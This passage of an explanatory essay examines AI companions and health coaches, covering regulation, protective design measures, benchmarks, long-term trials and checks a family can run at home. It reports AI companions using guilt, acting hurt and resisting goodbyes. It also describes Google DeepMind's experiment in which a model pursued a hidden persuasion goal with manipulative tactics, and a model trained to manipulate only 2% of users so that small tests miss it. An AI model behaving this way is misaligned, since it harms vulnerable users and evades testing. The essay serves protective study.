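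A company that can't tell which users are dependent may find it cheaper to remove virtual partners for everyone, even though the rules did not require this. Users who weren't being harmed then lose their companions, and dependent users lose theirs abruptly. Vague rules make this more likely, so the EU's KIDS Act could have the same effect, because it is unclear what counts as dependence under it.

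Amy Sutton, a British therapist, told TechRadar that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere". She blames the loneliness partly on the loss of places such as youth clubs and community centres. She still wants more regulation, because most AI tools keep people coming back and do little to help them move on. This is one therapist's view, but her warning is consistent with the experiments in which companions relieved loneliness in the short term.

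A law against specific conduct should harm users less than a broad one. If China had only banned companions from obstructing goodbyes, the platforms would have had little reason to delete anyone's virtual partner. A similar law could stop Ruth's pendant from acting hurt when she eats, and she could keep both the pendant and her diet. But companies can work around a narrow rule, for example by making the pendant go quiet after dessert.

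## Which designs keep the user in charge?

Laws can forbid guilt trips, but designers decide how easily Ruth can refuse her companion, leave it or find out what it is doing. The table lists eight measures they could take. Experiments offer some support for three of them: plain goodbyes, companions without needs, and letting users switch off sensing. The other five are inferences from past failures, and nobody appears to have tested them as remedies.

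| Measure | What it would interrupt | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept goodbyes without an appeal | Pressure to keep talking | Experiments with one goodbye per person | Less time in the app |
| Claim no needs | Guilt about leaving or refusing | Indirect, from trials of warmer and cooler models | Loses some emotional appeals that work |
| Plan how the companion will end | Sudden loss, or the threat of it | Inference | Money, and some users want no ending |
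| Let users inspect sensing and switch it off | Persuasion adapted to the body | One small experiment | Less personal advice |
| Let only the user change goals, after a wait | Targets that creep upwards | Inference | Slower changes |
| Let another person review advice | Isolation and unnoticed mistakes | Inference | Privacy |
| Make records portable | Dependence on one company | Inference | More copies of private data |
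| Keep affection away from locks, pumps and dispensers | Punishment through a device | Inference | Less convenience |

### Letting people go

The design with the best evidence is a companion that accepts the user's goodbye. That evidence comes from the farewell experiments. Users lose almost nothing with this design, and Flourish already uses it. If a goodbye suggests that someone may be suicidal, the companion should respond to the danger, which it can do without claiming to need them.

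A companion can also keep people talking before they try to say goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, companions ended nearly every message with a question. After one man said his companion had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. The study recommends leaving out constant questions and matching the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. An AI health coach has to ask some questions, but it can stop once it has the answers it needs.

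Knox and colleagues suggest that companions should avoid expressing fear or suffering unless doing so has a clear benefit that outweighs the harm. A companion could reassure its user by saying, for example, "I don't experience distress when offline." It should also welcome news of the user's friends. Kirk and colleagues' trial indirectly supports this, since people were less sad to part from the less warm models. But those models differed in several ways, so the trial can't show the effect of only removing claims that the companion needs the user.

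Users would probably still feel some guilt if a companion could not look sad. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, some users worried about whether they had returned their companion's care, and a companion can prompt that worry just by being kind. Users' health would also suffer slightly, because teenagers ate breakfast more often when their virtual pet could look sad. That seems acceptable in a product that people may use for years.

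Knox and colleagues also propose that companions should have natural endings. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home without dying. A companion could also become more independent or finish its job. This suits a health programme, where a companion like Ruth's could say less as walking became a habit. It would be much less suitable for someone with dementia, and a planned departure might still hurt anyone who was attached.

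Knox and colleagues want companies to publish, at launch, a plan for closures that users don't choose. The company might take out insurance to keep the service running for a while, promise to release the code, or hand the companion over to another organisation. Such a plan would have helped the owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs, some of whom held mourning ceremonies in Japan after repairs ended. But once the code was released, nobody could withdraw every copy if the companion turned out to be harmful.

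### Sensors, goals and pill dispensers

Wei and colleagues recommend a permanent indicator showing when a chatbot has data from the user's body and when it uses them. The indicator should show where the data go, not just a guess such as "stressed", which may be wrong. A real off switch would remove both the data and the instruction to adapt to them, without cutting the user off from the rest of the service. The system should also log which signals the model received and what it was told to do with them, so an outsider could check.

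Their experiment offers some support for the off switch, because people's opinions changed less often when the chatbot had neither the data nor the instruction. If Ruth used the switch, her companion could no longer detect that she had been sitting all day, but it could ask her. Someone who relies on a glucose sensor for insulin can't simply turn it off, so the switch should stop the companion from reading the sensor while the pump keeps working.

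Goals need protection too, because a companion that can change Ruth's target can keep raising it. Only she should be able to change it, and a waiting period would give her time to reconsider a change she agreed to during a persuasive conversation. British gambling sites already make customers wait at least 24 hours to raise a deposit limit, but not to lower it. A health companion could likewise make Ruth wait two days to raise her target from 6,000 steps to 10,000, but let her lower it at once if her knee hurt.

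The delay is harder to design for someone like Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. She might want it to wait before relaxing that rule. Designers could allow this for a shopping list, as long as she could still buy food herself and stop the assistant's reminders immediately.

A second person could catch advice that the user doesn't question. In their tutorial on health agents, Lee and colleagues give the user short explanations and give a coach a separate view, which shows the sensor readings, the user's usual levels, what triggered each message and the conversation around it. Most relatives need less detail. Ruth might let her sister see changes to her diet and medicine but keep her evening conversations private. She should choose the reviewer herself and be able to remove them, since an abusive partner would want this access most. Doctors have little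 time to read routine messages, so the system should alert them only to important changes, such as a skipped medicine or rapid weight loss.

Portable records would make it easier for Ruth to leave her companion. A list of her medicines, weights and appointments would be fairly simple to move to another product. The companion's memories of her are harder to move, and riskier, because the next company could use a record of what makes her feel guilty just as easily. She should be able to transfer her health records without those memories.

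The last measure is to keep the affectionate companion separate from any device that acts physically. A separate program with fixed rules would run the pill dispenser and announce doses in a plain voice. The companion could explain what the dispenser was doing but could not change a dose, hold back a tablet or unlock a door as a reward. If Ruth deleted the companion, her tablets would still arrive on time. Insulin pumps already have specialised control software, so the separation is technically possible. However, some people with dementia may take their pills when prompted by a warm voice but not by a plain one. A trial could compare the two voices without giving either control of the dispenser.

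### Why a warning is weak protection

Most attached users already know that their companion is a machine, so telling them doesn't correct a mistake. One man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* sent ChatGPT photos of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself," he said, but he was still deeply moved. A woman travelling alone knew that her companion had invented a story about eating at a nearby restaurant, but the story still made her feel less lonely.

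The companion may also contradict the warning. Another participant's companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth". A notice at the top of the screen is unlikely to counteract months of messages like that.

A warning about sensing has a different weakness, because users learn that a device is reading their pulse but not which sentence it changed as a result. In a small experiment, Wei and colleagues found hints that such a warning may also make people think less of a chatbot's arguments without protecting them from its influence. They also cite studies in which labels on AI-generated content more readily changed what people thought of the content than whether they chose or shared it.

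Warnings are easy to add, and people are entitled to know what they are talking to and what it measures. Warnings also help the few who really mistake a companion for a person, as Thongbue Wongbandue seems to have done, though the label on his chat didn't save him. But users who get only a warning must still notice and resist every attempt at influence, which is hardest for those who depend on the companion. An off switch or a fixed dose doesn't require this vigilance.

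### Testing replies before release

A developer can begin with a benchmark, which scores a model's replies to test prompts or conversations. *INTIMA* (2025) looks for replies that strengthen the bond, for example by flattering the user, acting human, claiming to be better than human company or prolonging the chat. It contrasts these with replies that maintain boundaries, for example by pointing the user to support from other people. *CompanionBench* (2026) includes a score for boundaries and safety, which is lowest when a reply encourages dependence, offers a diagnosis or misses a crisis. It also treats "I'll always be here" as a promise a companion shouldn't make.

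*CompanionBench* gives the same lowest mark to a cold "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional". *INTIMA*, by contrast, counts a model's reminders that it is artificial as maintaining a boundary. Penalising the cold reply seems right, because someone who feels dismissed may look for a companion with fewer safeguards.

Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new version, but they measure only what a model writes and not how it affects people. They can also miss a companion that manipulates only a few users. Williams and colleagues trained a model that manipulated just 2% of users, and a test of 50 randomly chosen user profiles would have about a 36% chance of including none of them. The test set therefore needs plenty of profiles of lonely and dependent users.

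Health companions also need tests with sensor data. Lee and colleagues built a teaching tool that generates readings from imaginary wearables, so designers can see how a "Motivating Coach" and an "Empathetic Companion" talk about the same bad night's sleep. Their checklist of problems covers pressure, shame, too many prompts, no stopping rules and no route to a human. They would replace "You must walk now" by asking whether some easy options would be useful. The tool is for a three-hour class, and they report no evidence that companions designed with it are safer.

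### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

The largest test on real people is Google DeepMind's assessment of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it monitors for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) then tested the model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

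The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the health version, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option, and the rest discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of the people it talked to, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while for the rest it was instructed not to deceive anyone.

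In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The second figure matters more for Ruth, because her companion's makers might give it a goal without ever mentioning guilt. At that rate, if tactics appeared at random, a conversation with five replies would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one. Another language model counted the tactics, and the researchers had checked its accuracy only for policy, so there are no matching figures for health.

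The model's effects were weakest in health. When told to manipulate, it reversed people's preference between the supplements more often than the cards did. But with or without that instruction, it made no significant difference to whether people gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult an adviser. This is mildly reassuring, but the cards in the health version posed as reviews from other people and were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

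Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably increase the model's influence. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear. The tactics may have annoyed them, or the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Either way, a developer can't judge the danger just by counting manipulative tactics.

Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as areas for future work. Their participants had a single text conversation with a model they had no bond with, so the study can't show what a companion could do after two years. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold as exploratory and aimed at models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. That threshold is too high for most of the harm in this area, since a companion that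 learned on its own to make Ruth skip lunch could stay far below it.

### Trials that last long enough

Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a companion that creates dependence may also please its users. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about subjects such as stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Attachment and satisfaction rose, but self-reported dependence did not. The researchers returned to the same people a year later to study problematic use, whereas a company could have taken the five-week results as proof of safety.

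The finding of no dependence at five weeks may be correct, but dependence may also take longer to develop, or people may not recognise it in themselves. Trials should therefore also measure changes that people may not think of as dependence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) points to the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people's preferences for emotional support changed substantially, although few of them became dependent. It argues that trying an AI for support makes people more likely to go back to it. A developer could ask people at the start and end of a trial whom they would turn to first after a bad day.

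*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a companion, and people whose lives are getting worse may both withdraw from friends and talk more to an AI. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that. About a quarter of those who did return had stopped using chatbots.

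A better test would randomly assign willing adults to a health companion or to the same reminders without one, and follow them for a year. Researchers would record their contact with other people, whom they ask for advice and whether they can manage without the product. They could easily test the last of these by switching off the conversation on a few days agreed in advance, leaving essential reminders running, and checking whether people still ate, slept and took their medicine normally. Such a trial would be too slow to repeat for every update, so Knox and colleagues also want companies to watch for harm after release, for example when users withdraw from friends or make sacrifices to protect the companion.

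### What a family can check in a week

Ruth and her sister can do a rougher version of these tests at home. They can't diagnose dependence this way, but they may find a problem neither of them had noticed.

The first is to leave the companion off for a day. Beforehand, they should write down Ruth's medicines and set an ordinary alarm, and they should leave on any pump, dispenser or monitor she needs. Missing the companion a little is normal. It is more worrying if she panics, can't organise her meals without it or secretly turns it back on. They should also check whether it messages her phone while it is supposed to be off or acts hurt when she returns.

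They can then list the health advice Ruth has followed in the past month and who gave it. If all of it came from the companion, she should show the list to a doctor or pharmacist, starting with any change to her medicines, salt or meals. The man who replaced his salt with bromide might have avoided three weeks in hospital if he had done this. They can also ask whether she has stopped telling her doctor things because she has already told the companion.

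For the third check, Ruth refuses a harmless suggestion, such as a walk, on three different days, saying only "No, thanks." A good companion might ask once whether something is wrong, or offer a shorter walk, and then drop the subject. It is a bad sign if the companion keeps asking, says it is disappointed, or is colder that evening when she mentions something else. If it also does her shopping, she can cancel an item and see whether the companion adds it again the following week.

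Ruth's sister should do all this with her, since secretly reading her conversations would also be a form of control. If Ruth is losing weight quickly or has stopped taking a prescribed medicine, they should call her doctor that day and do the checks later.
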